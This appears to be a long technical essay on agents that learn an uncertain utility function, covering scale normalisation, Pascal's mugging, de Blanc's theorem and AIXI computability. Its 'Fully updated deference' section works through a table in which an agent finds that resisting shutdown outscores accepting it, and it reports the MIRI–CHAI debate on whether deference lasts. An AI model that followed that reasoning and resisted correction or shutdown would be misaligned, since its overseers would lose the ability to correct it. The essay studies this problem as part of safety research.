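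London and Mohseni's own theorem, on refining coarse options, relies on a different source of value. Suppose the student values "medicine" at 6, and choosing it would make her equally likely to end up in surgery or general practice. She thinks reflection will show that one is worth 9 and the other 3, but she doesn't yet know which. The average stays at 6 either way, but after reflecting she can gain 3 by choosing the better speciality instead of accepting the average. She gains nothing if the hospital decides which speciality she enters, so the theorem depends on her being able to choose between the finer options.

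The proposed stopping rule is to reflect again only if the next round would add more value than it uses up. If successive rounds add 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and each uses up 1, the agent should do two rounds and then act, for a net gain of 2.5. Looking only one round ahead is safe if the gains keep shrinking, as the rule assumes. Otherwise the agent could stop too early, for example when it must answer a question that is useless by itself before a useful second question makes sense.

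### Putting utility functions on one scale

The table assumed a common scale, but each function's unit is arbitrary. If we double the banker's column, it represents the same values as before, with banking now worth 16 and medicine still 0. The expected utility of banking rises from 5.6 to 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16 = 8.8, and the student should now choose banking. (Adding a constant does no harm. Adding 100 to the banker's column raises both careers by 40.)

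The computer scientist Craig Boutilier discusses the same problem for programs that make decisions for a user whose utility function is uncertain. A free and perfect test would avoid the problem, because the student would then follow only one function. But the scale affects how much she should pay for a test and every choice she makes while some uncertainty remains.

A universal prior gives no useful way to set the scale of a utility function, because it includes a program for *U* and an only slightly longer one for 1,000 × *U*. These represent the same values but affect the average by very different amounts, and if the multiplier has no limit, the average may not exist. A designer who writes a value specification also fixes the scales of the functions in it, perhaps without noticing.

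Philosophers have studied this mostly as a problem about moral theories. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, imagines a lottery winner who gives probability 0.4 to a theory on which donating to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and helping relatives is worth 10. The winner gives probability 0.6 to another theory, on which the charity is worth 40 and the relatives 60. Donating to the charity then has an expected value of 424, compared with 40 for helping relatives. If we divide the first theory's numbers by 100, helping relatives has the higher expected value, about 36 compared with 28. Makins also describes "swamping", in which a theory that the agent thinks is almost certainly false settles every decision because its numbers are so large.

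Makins's remedy is to ask how much the agent would desire each option if a given theory were true. That may help someone who is unsure about morality but knows her own desires. It helps much less here, because the agent's uncertainty includes how strong its desires are.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares several ways to set the scales. Range normalisation, which Ted Lockhart proposed for moral theories, gives every function the same distance between its best and worst options. The paper's counterexample is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad as the difference between the best and worst utilitarian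 outcomes, so she must tell the truth. She would have to do so even if she gave the ban a probability of one in a hundred million, because that fraction of a range of twenty billion lives is still 200 lives.

As possible alternatives to range normalisation, Amartya Sen suggested equalising the distance from the mean to the worst option, and Andrew Sepielli suggested equalising the distance from the best option to the mean. Both methods can give unequal influence to two functions that are mirror images of each other. Suppose one function rates five options 0, 10, 10, 10, 10 and another rates them 10, 0, 0, 0, 0. The best option is 2 above the mean for the first function and 8 above it for the second, so Sepielli's method gives the first function four times the influence of the second. Sen's method gives the second function four times the influence of the first.

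The paper tentatively favours variance normalisation, which gives every function the same average squared distance from its mean. Its main argument is geometrical. A function that rates all options equally has no influence on a choice, so one can measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest such function. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so functions with equal variance have equal influence. Other measures of distance support range normalisation or equalising the average distance from the median, and the paper concedes that this argument alone doesn't settle which measure to use. A second argument, based on voting power, supports equalising either the variance or the average difference between pairs of options, depending on whether one counts how much is at stake in each vote.

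One could instead match functions on options where they seem to agree, but the result depends on which options are used. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing and average utilitarianism takes the mean, so the two agree about worlds with only one person. If we match them there, one extra unit of wellbeing for one person in a world of eight billion counts eight billion times as much for the total view as for the average view. If we match them on worlds with 10^100 people, the average view dominates nearly every real decision.

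All the statistical methods aim at what the paper calls "equal say", meaning that equally probable theories have equal influence. I don't find this very attractive for an agent learning its own values. The student may not know whether her career matters enormously to her or hardly at all. If these are two candidate functions, equalising their spread removes the difference she needs to know about. The paper acknowledges a related worry, that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory.

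### Why the scale has to stay fixed

When the agent sets the scale also matters. A "narrow" method rescales the functions for each decision, using only the options then available. *Statistical normalization methods* proves that every narrow method can lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and C over A. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) finds a further problem that arises when the agent expects to learn.

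Suppose you give two theories a probability of 0.5 each, and you know that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 0.6. You will then choose between a risky option, worth 5 on the theory the argument favours and 1 on the other, and a safe option worth 4 on both. With only two options, range and variance normalisation both make the gap between them the same size on each theory, so you follow the more probable theory and take the risk. But if the first theory is true, the argument will favour it with probability 0.6. Always taking the risk then has an expected value, by that theory's standard, of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, which is less than the 4 from playing safe. The same calculation holds for the second theory, so your plan is worse on average than playing safe whichever theory is true.

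An agent that fixes the scale of each possible utility function before it learns anything, and keeps those scales, never chooses a plan that is worse than another available plan under every function. It scores each plan by a weighted sum of the plan's values under those functions, so the worse plan always gets a lower total. This holds even if the scales are badly chosen.

The "broad" version of variance normalisation is meant to supply fixed scales by averaging over all the options the agent might ever face. Gustafsson replies that the variance is undefined for some theories with no upper or lower limit on value. Weighting the options by the agent's original prior can avoid this, but he finds it implausible that what you should do now depends on priors you held in the past. This objection seems weaker against a Bayesian agent with a universal prior, because all its current probabilities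 already depend on its original prior. Somebody still has to choose the prior over options, just as somebody has to choose the universal machine.

### When there is nothing left to learn

An agent can run out of evidence while it is still uncertain. If no future observation would change the probabilities of the candidate utility functions, P(*U* | *h′*) equals P(*U* | *h*) for every possible future. The weights in Dewey's rule are then constant, so the agent maximises a fixed weighted average of the candidates. It gains nothing more by running tests or consulting other people to learn about its values. In practice it loses its reason to investigate earlier, once gathering the remaining evidence would sacrifice more expected utility than the evidence would add.

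The agent's initial uncertainty about its utility function limits how much it can expect to learn. If two candidate utility functions are equally probable, that uncertainty is one bit, so the agent can expect all its future observations together to provide at most one bit of information about which is true. Over a long life, the agent will learn almost nothing about its values from most observations.

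When an agent can learn nothing more, the option with the highest average utility may be one that no candidate function ranks first. Suppose the student could also manage a hospital's finances, a job worth 7 under either function. At her original probabilities, this beats medicine's 6 and banking's 5.6. If she could learn nothing more, she would take it permanently, despite being certain that another job was better. The scale problem also becomes permanent once learning ends. In the earlier example, where no trial could separate the two functions and the agent stayed 89% confident in the shorter one, it would keep acting on weights of 0.89 and 0.11 and on whatever scales it had given the functions.

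### Fully updated deference

This limit matters to people who hope that uncertainty will make an artificial agent accept correction. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded, works on agents that try to maximise a human utility function they don't yet know. If a person reaches for the off switch, the agent should take this as evidence that it has misunderstood her. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this deference won't last. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute using an agent that thinks humans are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

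The agent starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. This rules out blue paperclips and leaves the other two possibilities at probability 0.5 each. Suppose the best achievable outcome under the true function is worth 1, humans left to themselves would achieve 0.6, and staying on to find out what they want would lose the agent 0.05.

| What the agent does | Expected utility |
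| --- | --- |
| Keeps making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Makes only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Makes half of each | 0.5 |
| Lets the humans switch it off | 0.6 |
| Resists, learns which function is true, then maximises it | 0.95 |

Without the option in the last row, the agent accepts shutdown. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for shutdown, because with a thousand equally likely candidates a guess would have an expected value of only 0.001. But the last option is still better than shutdown as long as the agent loses little utility by learning. The calculation is the same as for the student, except that the agent learns from humans instead of from a summer on the ward. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no further reason to defer to them.

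Designers could try to remove the last row by making the agent believe that it can't learn the true function by watching people, but that would also undermine the row above. Letting humans decide is worth 0.6 only if their actions depend on what they want, and in that case the agent can learn from those actions.

Russell's main reply concerns the last option. If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, taking it is worth 0, but offering it to a person who knows which and can veto it is worth 5. So an uncertain agent should let people control the off switch. Russell points out that staying on to gather evidence is also an action and might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. The agent should therefore let people veto that too, unless it is certain to be harmless. Yudkowsky answers that an agent can foresee when it will have all the useful evidence,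 and will protect itself now so that it can act then. Russell doubts the table's 0.95, since a programmer who knows what she wants may have good reason to stop the agent from observing any longer. That can make the agent defer for longer, but it gives the agent no reason to defer after it has learned what she knows.

Russell also objects that the example assigns zero probability to every function outside the list. Ivan Vendrov, who proposed the Solomonoff prior over programs as a remedy, focused his reply on this fault. Suppose the humans' true utility function is on the agent's list. If the agent is right that staying on would serve that function better, then switching it off would be a mistake by the humans' own standard. If the agent is wrong, the error is in its beliefs, and Vendrov expected more capable systems to make fewer such errors. One commenter objected that the agent's rule for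 learning values partly determines what it counts as a mistake, so greater capability would not correct a bad rule.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Vendrov that uncertainty about utility doesn't by itself keep an agent open to correction once it has updated on all the evidence. Someone still has to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data, and many researchers consider that the hard part. Because these researchers expect to get the procedure wrong, they want agents that accept correction. Assuming a correct prior therefore sets aside the problem they hoped correction would solve.

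Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much shorter than a description of those preferences. Russell compares finding such a rule to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. But one can prove a square-root algorithm correct by squaring its answer, and there is no comparable check on a rule for learning values.

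I think Christiano is right that the difficulty lies in specifying values. A universal prior fixes the problem in the three-function example, but an agent with that prior and a poor value specification could still finish learning with most of its weight on a wrong function and resist anyone who tried to correct it. Vendrov's more modest position is still tenable, and Christiano found a version of it plausible. On this view, a procedure that is good enough for now could let people use more capable systems safely while they work on a better one.

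## Is expected utility always defined under a universal prior?

Dewey's rule ranks actions by their average utility over every future the agent considers possible. A universal prior allows infinitely many futures, so this average may not exist.

Suppose a prior gives hypotheses weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the utilities under them are 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on, each 1.5 times the last, the weighted terms shrink and add up to 3. If the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, every weighted term is 1 and the sum grows without limit. If they are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, the running total alternates between −1 and 0, and listing the hypotheses in a different order can make it rise or fall without limit.

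This can't happen when the agent predicts observations, because each hypothesis adds at most its own weight to a probability. A hypothesis's contribution to expected utility has no such limit unless the utility function is bounded.

### Short programs and enormous numbers

Yudkowsky named the resulting problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007 and returned to it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). A stranger asks you for five dollars and promises to use powers from outside our universe to save 3↑↑↑3 lives. 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. A short program can compute it. If the shortest hypothesis on which he is telling the truth takes 1,000 bits, its weight is about 10^(−301), and the expected number of lives saved is still enormous. Specifying 3↑↑↑4 lives instead takes only a few more bits, so that hypothesis adds vastly more to the expectation,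 and there is always another that adds more still.

Expected utility becomes undefined only if the stakes grow much faster than an exponential of the program's length, so a large number alone is not enough. For example, an offer to save 10^100 lives has a small expected value if the story behind it takes much more than 332 bits to specify, since 2^(−332) is about 10^(−100).

### De Blanc's theorem

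Peter de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, turned this into a theorem. It makes four assumptions:

- The agent gives some probability to every computable environment, here a rule that turns the agent's actions into its perceptions.
- A program can read an environment's code and calculate a positive lower bound on its probability. Weights of 2^(−length) satisfy this.
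- Utility depends only on the agent's sequence of perceptions.
- Utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can exploit. Given any number, the program can find a finite run of perceptions that guarantees a higher utility.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also unbounded below in the same way, expected utility is always undefined. Infinite expected utility is hardly more useful than undefined expected utility, because all policies then tie. De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) had already proved a simpler version, in which a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

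To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent's utility is the number on its next payslip, with no upper limit. Put all programs in a numbered list, and let B(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs prints before halting. No computable function *f* satisfies *f*(*n*) ≥ B(*n*) for every *n*. If one did, a program could find its own position *m* in the list and print *f*(*m*) + 1, so B(*m*) would be at least *f*(*m*) + 1, a contradiction. If B(*n*) exceeded *f*(*n*) for only finitely many *n*, adding a large enough constant to *f* would give a computable function of the kind just ruled out. So for every computable *f*, B(*n*) exceeds *f*(*n*) infinitely often.

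Each program that prints a number can be turned into an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers a payslip for that number, whatever the agent does. The conversion only adds a fixed wrapper to the program, so there is a computable function *q* such that each environment built from the first *n* programs has a probability of at least 1/*q*(*n*). Since B(*n*) exceeds *q*(*n*) for infinitely many *n*, infinitely many environments each contribute more than 1 to the expected utility, and the sum has no finite value.

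More experience doesn't help, because these environments are consistent with everything the agent has observed. Comparing two policies by the difference in their utilities doesn't help either, because the huge terms need not cancel. If the policies differ in their next action, one can construct environments that give enormous utility only for the first policy's action, and others that give it only for the second's. The series of differences then has infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it doesn't converge.

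De Blanc considers the third assumption the most questionable. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. Letting utility depend on actions as well changes little, because once we fix a computable policy, the perceptions determine the actions. Letting utility depend on the world behind the perceptions is a bigger change. Hibbard (2012) proposes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent first infer a model of its environment and then calculate utility from the model, so that it gains nothing by tampering with its own senses.

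The theorem doesn't cover such functions, and de Blanc says that whether their expected utilities exist depends on the function. But the mugging can work even if the agent never perceives the lives it saves. A function that counts happy people in the agent's model is just as vulnerable as one based on payslips, since short programs can contain 3↑↑↑3 people. Hibbard's agents avoid the problem because their utilities lie between 0 and 1 and their discount weights have a finite sum.

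### Bounds, discounts and penalties

A bounded utility function always has an expected value, because an average of numbers between 0 and 1 is also between 0 and 1. But imposing a bound on a utility function changes the agent's values, unlike changing its zero point or unit. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the drawback. In its example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if you let him multiply the probability of getting them by 0.999, and he repeats the offer as often as you like. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21.

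Someone who values each year equally accepts every trade. Now suppose *x* years are worth *x*/(*x* + 100), which can never reach 1. You stop after five trades, with 100,000 years at a probability of about 99.5%. You would refuse to multiply the probability by 0.999 again, however many years you were offered, because the payoff is already worth just over 99.9% of the maximum. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. They call it recklessness to be willing to give up any sure payoff for a tiny chance of a large enough one. They prove that any theory that avoids both must rank some options inconsistently, with A better than B and B better than C but A not better than C.

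Another problem with recklessness is that an unbounded utility function allows gambles like the one above with utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on. This is the St Petersburg gamble, which seems better than every one of its possible outcomes. Most people will never be offered such a gamble, but an agent with a universal prior and an unbounded utility function faces something like it in every choice. For such an agent, timidity is therefore a much smaller problem than recklessness. Timidity makes some of its choices look odd, but without a bound it cannot choose by expected utility at all.

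Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, guarantees a finite expected utility only if rewards are bounded. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, rewards between 0 and 1 have a weighted total of at most 1. But if a single reward can be arbitrarily large, an environment can deliver 3↑↑↑3 at the first step, where discounting only halves it.

One could instead change the prior, for example by adding the "leverage penalty" suggested by the economist Robin Hanson. Among *X* people, only a handful can decide the fate of all the others, so your probability of being one of them should be roughly 1/*X*. Multiplying this by stakes of *X* gives a moderate term. *Pascal's Muggle* notes that the prior must also penalise complexity, or infinitely many moderate terms will still add up to infinity. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to the combined penalty, which violates its second assumption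 because no program can calculate suitable lower bounds on the probabilities for every piece of code.

Under the penalty, if the stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives (10^(10^100)), you must remain almost certain that he is lying, even if he tears open the sky to prove his powers. By the essay's estimate, a century of sensory data could multiply the odds by at most about 10^(10^26), which is far too little to overcome the penalty. You would also have to reject a simple physical theory that fits all the data if it implied that our descendants could number a googolplex.

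If the hole in the sky is a billion times more probable if he is honest than if he is lying, the expected number of lives saved rises from about one to about a billion, whatever number he named. You would pay the five dollars while remaining almost certain that it did no good, so your behaviour would be more sensible than your beliefs. Yudkowsky found this unsatisfactory but knew of no better prior.

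Hanson's argument has a more serious problem when the agent is learning its utility function. The argument concerns how many people can control the fate of many others. It gives no reason to doubt that an agent might receive a payslip with an enormous number on it, so it doesn't help if one of the candidate functions assigns high utility to such numbers. A bound on utility works regardless of what the function assigns utility to, so it is the best of these remedies for such an agent.

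### One unbounded candidate is enough

Suppose our student is 99.9% sure that her true utility function has values between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the payslip function. For each policy, her expected utility is 0.999 times a finite number plus 0.001 times something infinite or undefined, so it is infinite or undefined too. This remains true even if evidence makes the payslip function a million times less probable. To avoid it, she would need to rule out the payslip function completely, or have another unbounded candidate that happened to cancel it exactly.

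Beckstead and Thomas reach a similar conclusion about uncertainty between theories of value. Suppose your preferences follow expected utility, and you rank two options the same way whenever all the theories you find possible agree on the ranking. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. If one of those theories is reckless, you will be too, however unlikely you think it is. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that this could count against applying expected utility to such uncertainty.

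A universal prior on utility functions automatically includes these candidates. The programs for "the figure on the payslip" and many other unbounded functions like it are short. Ivan Vendrov's proposal to use the Solomonoff prior over programs therefore needs a restriction before an agent can act on it.

Expected utility may be infinite even if each candidate utility function is bounded. If the *n*th candidate has probability 2^(−*n*) and utilities up to 2^*n*, each can add as much as 1 to the average, and the sum may still be infinite. The simplest solution is to give all the candidates a common bound, for instance by squeezing every program's output into the range from 0 to 1. A candidate with a probability of 0.1% can then move the average by at most 0.001. But squeezing an unbounded function preserves only its ranking of outcomes that are certain, and changes its ranking of gambles.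 If the student's true function is unbounded, she will therefore learn a more cautious substitute for it.

### From rewards to general utility functions

AIXI is Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which follows the policy with the highest expected total reward under a universal prior on environments. It receives rewards as numbers in its observations and usually discounts later ones. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the total reward with any continuous utility function on histories, so the model can describe agents whose goals don't arrive as a reward signal.

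A utility function is continuous if the amount that later events can change a history's utility shrinks towards zero as the history gets longer. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all the rewards after step 20 add at most about a millionth to the utility.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. An agent can act once, at any step *t*, for a utility of 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever is worth 0, so there is no best policy. The utility function is bounded, so every policy has a well-defined expected utility. But the function isn't continuous, because however long the agent has waited, acting later could still raise its utility from 0 to nearly 1.

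Continuity prevents this. Suppose a sequence of policies has expected utilities that approach the highest possible level. There are only finitely many actions, so infinitely many of these policies share the same first action. Among those, infinitely many also agree on what to do after each possible first observation, and so on. Continuing this way defines a limiting policy, which matches some members of the sequence for as many steps as we like. Under continuity, what happens after those steps hardly matters, so the limiting policy attains the highest level. The waiting example lacks continuity, and its limiting policy, "never act", is worth much less than the policies leading up to it.

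Continuity also avoids de Blanc's problem when there are finitely many possible actions and observations, because a continuous utility function must then be bounded. If it were unbounded, it would still be unbounded after some first step, then after some second step, and so on. Along that infinite history, later events could always change the utility by arbitrarily large amounts, so the function would not be continuous.

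Continuity excludes some recognisable values. For example, a function worth 1 if the agent never lies and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because a lie at any later date would reduce its value from 1 to 0. This function still has a best policy, so continuity is sufficient but not necessary for one to exist.

When an agent is unsure of its utility function, Dewey's score uses the agent's probabilities for the candidate functions at the end of a history. Later evidence can always overturn these probabilities, so the score may be discontinuous even if every candidate is continuous. But as in the case of the sandwich drone, a Bayesian agent that can't influence which function is true can instead use its current probabilities, together with the predictions it would make if each candidate were true. Each candidate's expected utility then depends continuously on the policy. If the candidates share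 a common bound, the average of their expected utilities does too, so a best policy still exists.

### Death or ignorance?

A universal prior also leaves some probability unassigned, because some programs stop printing. To calculate an expected utility, the agent has to give this missing probability a utility.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the amount by which a semimeasure's probabilities for the next observation fall short of 1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. The paper proves that AIXI treats death exactly like entering a state that gives a reward of zero forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if all other rewards are positive and seeks death if they are all negative. Subtracting a constant from every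 reward can switch the agent from the first behavior to the second.

Wyeth and Hutter instead interpret a program that stops as having merely failed to predict what comes next. The missing probability then represents ignorance, and it could belong to any continuation of the history so far. A cautious option is to assign it to the continuation with the lowest utility. The resulting expected utility is the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability. If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever, so both interpretations give the same expected utility.

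They come apart in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment. At each step the agent takes action 1 for a reward of 1 or action 2 for a reward of 2, but each time it takes action 2 there is a probability of 1/2 that the history ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. With action 2, the agent receives its reward at step *t* with probability 2^(−*t*), so on the death reading that policy is worth

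2 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/8 × 1/8 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

The agent should therefore always choose action 1 over always choosing action 2.

On the pessimistic ignorance reading, the worst continuation gives the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step, because the missing probability need not follow the environment's rule that action 2 gives 2. The agent therefore receives at least 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1. Always taking action 2 adds an extra 1 at each step that the history reaches, which contributes 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. That policy is now worth 4/3, while always taking action 1 is still worth 1, so the preferred policy changes.

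| Reading | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Pessimistic ignorance | 1 | 4/3 |
| Death, after subtracting 1 from every reward | 0 | 1/3 |
| Pessimistic ignorance, after subtracting 1 from every reward | 0 | 1/3 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward only moves the zero point, so it should not change the agent's choice. Under the pessimistic reading it doesn't, because the value of the worst continuation shifts with all the others. Under the death reading the subtraction can change the choice, because the value of death stays at zero. The designer can prevent this by explicitly assigning utilities to finite histories and shifting those too, which Wyeth and Hutter's framework allows.

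The pessimistic reading is also odd, because the agent's choice can depend on a reward that the environment never pays. If 0 were on the list of possible rewards, the worst continuation would pay 0 forever. The value of action 2 would fall back to 2/3, and the agent would prefer action 1 again.

It is doubtful that missing probability has much to do with death. A program can stop printing for reasons unrelated to the agent's survival, and in *AIXI with general utility functions*, a summary of the paper, Wyeth says that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation. Even under that interpretation, an agent would learn little about its risk of dying. Each time it survives action 2, the odds favoring the safe environment over the perilous one double, so ten survivals multiply them by 1,024. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows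 goes to zero, whatever the real risk, because only death could correct the estimate and the agent can't observe its own death.

Ignorance seems the better description, but it doesn't justify pessimism, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. One could instead rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, as Solomonoff did.

The Choquet integral does have a computational advantage. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility function from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value of the best policy from below. The sum for action 2 shows why. It started with a guaranteed minimum and added something for each further step the history might reach. Longer histories can only raise the guaranteed minimum, so the estimated value never falls as the estimates of their probabilities rise. On the death reading this can fail when rewards are negative, because raising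 the estimated probability of receiving such a reward lowers the estimated value. Wyeth and Hutter also note that being able to approximate the best policy's value in this way does not directly make AIXI's actions any easier to compute.

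## How much of this can be computed?

The guarantees about Solomonoff's predictions depend on giving some weight to every computable hypothesis. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no program can make predictions with this property. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for inductive reasoning, but the argument applies equally to Solomonoff's.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

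Suppose a program takes any finite string of bits and outputs an exact probability that the next bit is 1. We can build a sequence by running the program on the bits so far and adding a 1 if it gives 1 a probability below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the program is. But the program never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its log loss grows by at least one bit at every step. Another program that computes the sequence and predicts each bit with certainty has no loss. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some computable sequence.

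The predictor from the raven example gives 1 a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* 1s in *n* bits. This probability starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then drops to 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which brings it back to 1/2, and so on. The sequence is 010101…, and the predictor's probability for 1 stays close to 1/2 forever, even though the pattern is simple.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the same construction to prove that M is incomputable. If a program could compute M, another could print M's diagonal sequence, and M would give the first *t* bits a probability of at most 2^(−*t*). By dominance, that probability cannot fall below the weight of the program that prints the sequence. If the weight is 2^(−100), the two bounds contradict each other at the 101st bit.

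### What semimeasures gain

Levin's semimeasures avoid part of this problem. To see how, consider programs that turn one whole number into another. No program can list exactly those that give an output for every input. If one could, we could define *g*(*n*) as the *n*th listed program's output on *n*, plus 1. Then *g* would also be a program that gives an output for every input, but it would differ from every program on the list. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. If we define *g* from this list instead, *g* is on the list, and there is no contradiction because *g* never halts on its own number.

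Sterkenburg presents Levin's framework as the same approach applied to probabilities. Because the framework includes every monotone machine, even those that stop printing, a mixture over all of them is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure and so belongs to the class it dominates. One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ) each time a program of length ℓ finishes printing x.

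But prediction requires the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and both the numerator and the denominator grow as the search goes on. Suppose the search reaches the programs of the toy machine in the order B, A, C, D. After the data 11, the estimated probability of another 1 is first 0, then 2/3, then 4/7 and finally 1/2. We know that 1/2 is final because the toy machine has only four programs, but on a universal machine there are always more programs to search, and the estimate may move in either direction.

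Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no method can approximate these predictions from below. Suppose one could. We give M a sequence of 1s until the approximation of its probability for another 1 exceeds 1/2, which must eventually happen because M learns the sequence 111…. We then add a 0 and repeat these steps forever. The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions should converge to the correct bits. But M gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 each time we add a 0, which is a contradiction. The proof needs an approximation from below because only then does an estimate above 1/2 guarantee that the true probability is above 1/2.

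M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. Repeating Putnam's construction with a halting oracle (an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program halts) shows that no limit-computable predictor is as good as every other limit-computable one. The same argument works at every higher level of computability.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI compared

Leike and Hutter worked out how computable each version of Solomonoff induction is, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) does the same for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent.

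| Quantity | Level |
| --- | --- |
| M(x), the probability of a string | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
| M's probability for the next bit | Limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| The same, with M rescaled to add up to one | Limit-computable, not lower semicomputable |
| M without the programs that stop printing | Not limit-computable |
| An action within ε of AIXI's best | Limit-computable, not computable |
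| AIXI's exact best action | Limit-computable given a halting oracle, not computable |
| An action within ε of the best, on AIXI's original definition | Not limit-computable |

The negative results in the last four rows hold for particular universal machines.

Finding an exactly optimal action is harder than finding a nearly optimal one because of ties. If a program calculates the expected utilities of medicine and banking to a million decimal places and finds no difference, a later digit might still separate them. An agent that accepts anything within ε of the best can stop once each estimate has an error below ε/2 and take the option with the higher estimate. Because of ties, even in a computable environment that the agent already knows, the exact best action is only limit-computable, although a near-best action is computable.

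A different problem with AIXI's original definition is that it counts only histories that continue forever. In the "perilous" environment, action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history each time, so an agent that always takes it survives forever with probability zero. The original definition gives this policy a value of zero, even though the agent expects to collect rewards totalling 2/3 before the end. Leike and Hutter replace the original definition with a recursive one that adds up rewards as they arrive, which brings near-optimal behaviour down to the limit-computable level.

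Leike argues that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be at least limit-computable. Such an ideal has an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted at any point to give its current answer. An ordinary computer can't approximate anything above that level. The standard is weak, because there is no way to know when interrupting the algorithm how far the current answer is from the final one.

### What learning values adds

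An agent that puts a universal prior on utility functions has a list of programs, some of which never return a number. No program can reliably filter these out. Given any program *p*, we can write a utility program that first runs *p* and then outputs 1 regardless of the history. The utility program returns a number if and only if *p* halts, so a reliable filter would solve the halting problem.

A program also can't decide in general whether two candidates represent the same values. Suppose histories can have any finite length, and one utility function gives 1 to life as a doctor and 0 to life as a banker. A second function does the same, except that it swaps the two numbers for any history with more steps than the program *p* takes to halt. The second function always returns a number, because it only has to run *p* for as many steps as the history contains. The two functions are the same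 exactly when *p* never halts. An agent that tries one history after another will eventually find a difference if there is one, but it can't prove this way that there is none.

Duplicates on the list don't distort the agent's choices, since each program adds its own share to the expected utility. But they make it hard to say how probable the doctor's utility function is. That probability is the total weight of all the programs that compute the function, and no algorithm can separate those programs from the rest.

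One possible remedy for programs that never return a number is based on Levin's approach. Each program may print any number of values between 0 and 1, and its utility for a history is the upper limit of those values, or 0 if it prints none. Every program then defines a bounded utility function, so none have to be filtered out. However, the agent can't tell a history with a low utility from one with a high utility that the program hasn't printed yet.

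Now suppose that the agent has a universal prior on environments and a value specification η. After history *h*, the odds between two candidates are

P(*U* | *h*) / P(*U*′ | *h*) = [Σ *w*(μ) P(*U* | η, μ) P(*h* | μ)] / [Σ *w*(μ) P(*U*′ | η, μ) P(*h* | μ)].

If a program can approximate η's probabilities from below, it can approximate both sums from below. Leike and Hutter note that a ratio of limit-computable quantities is limit-computable if the denominator isn't zero, so the odds are limit-computable.

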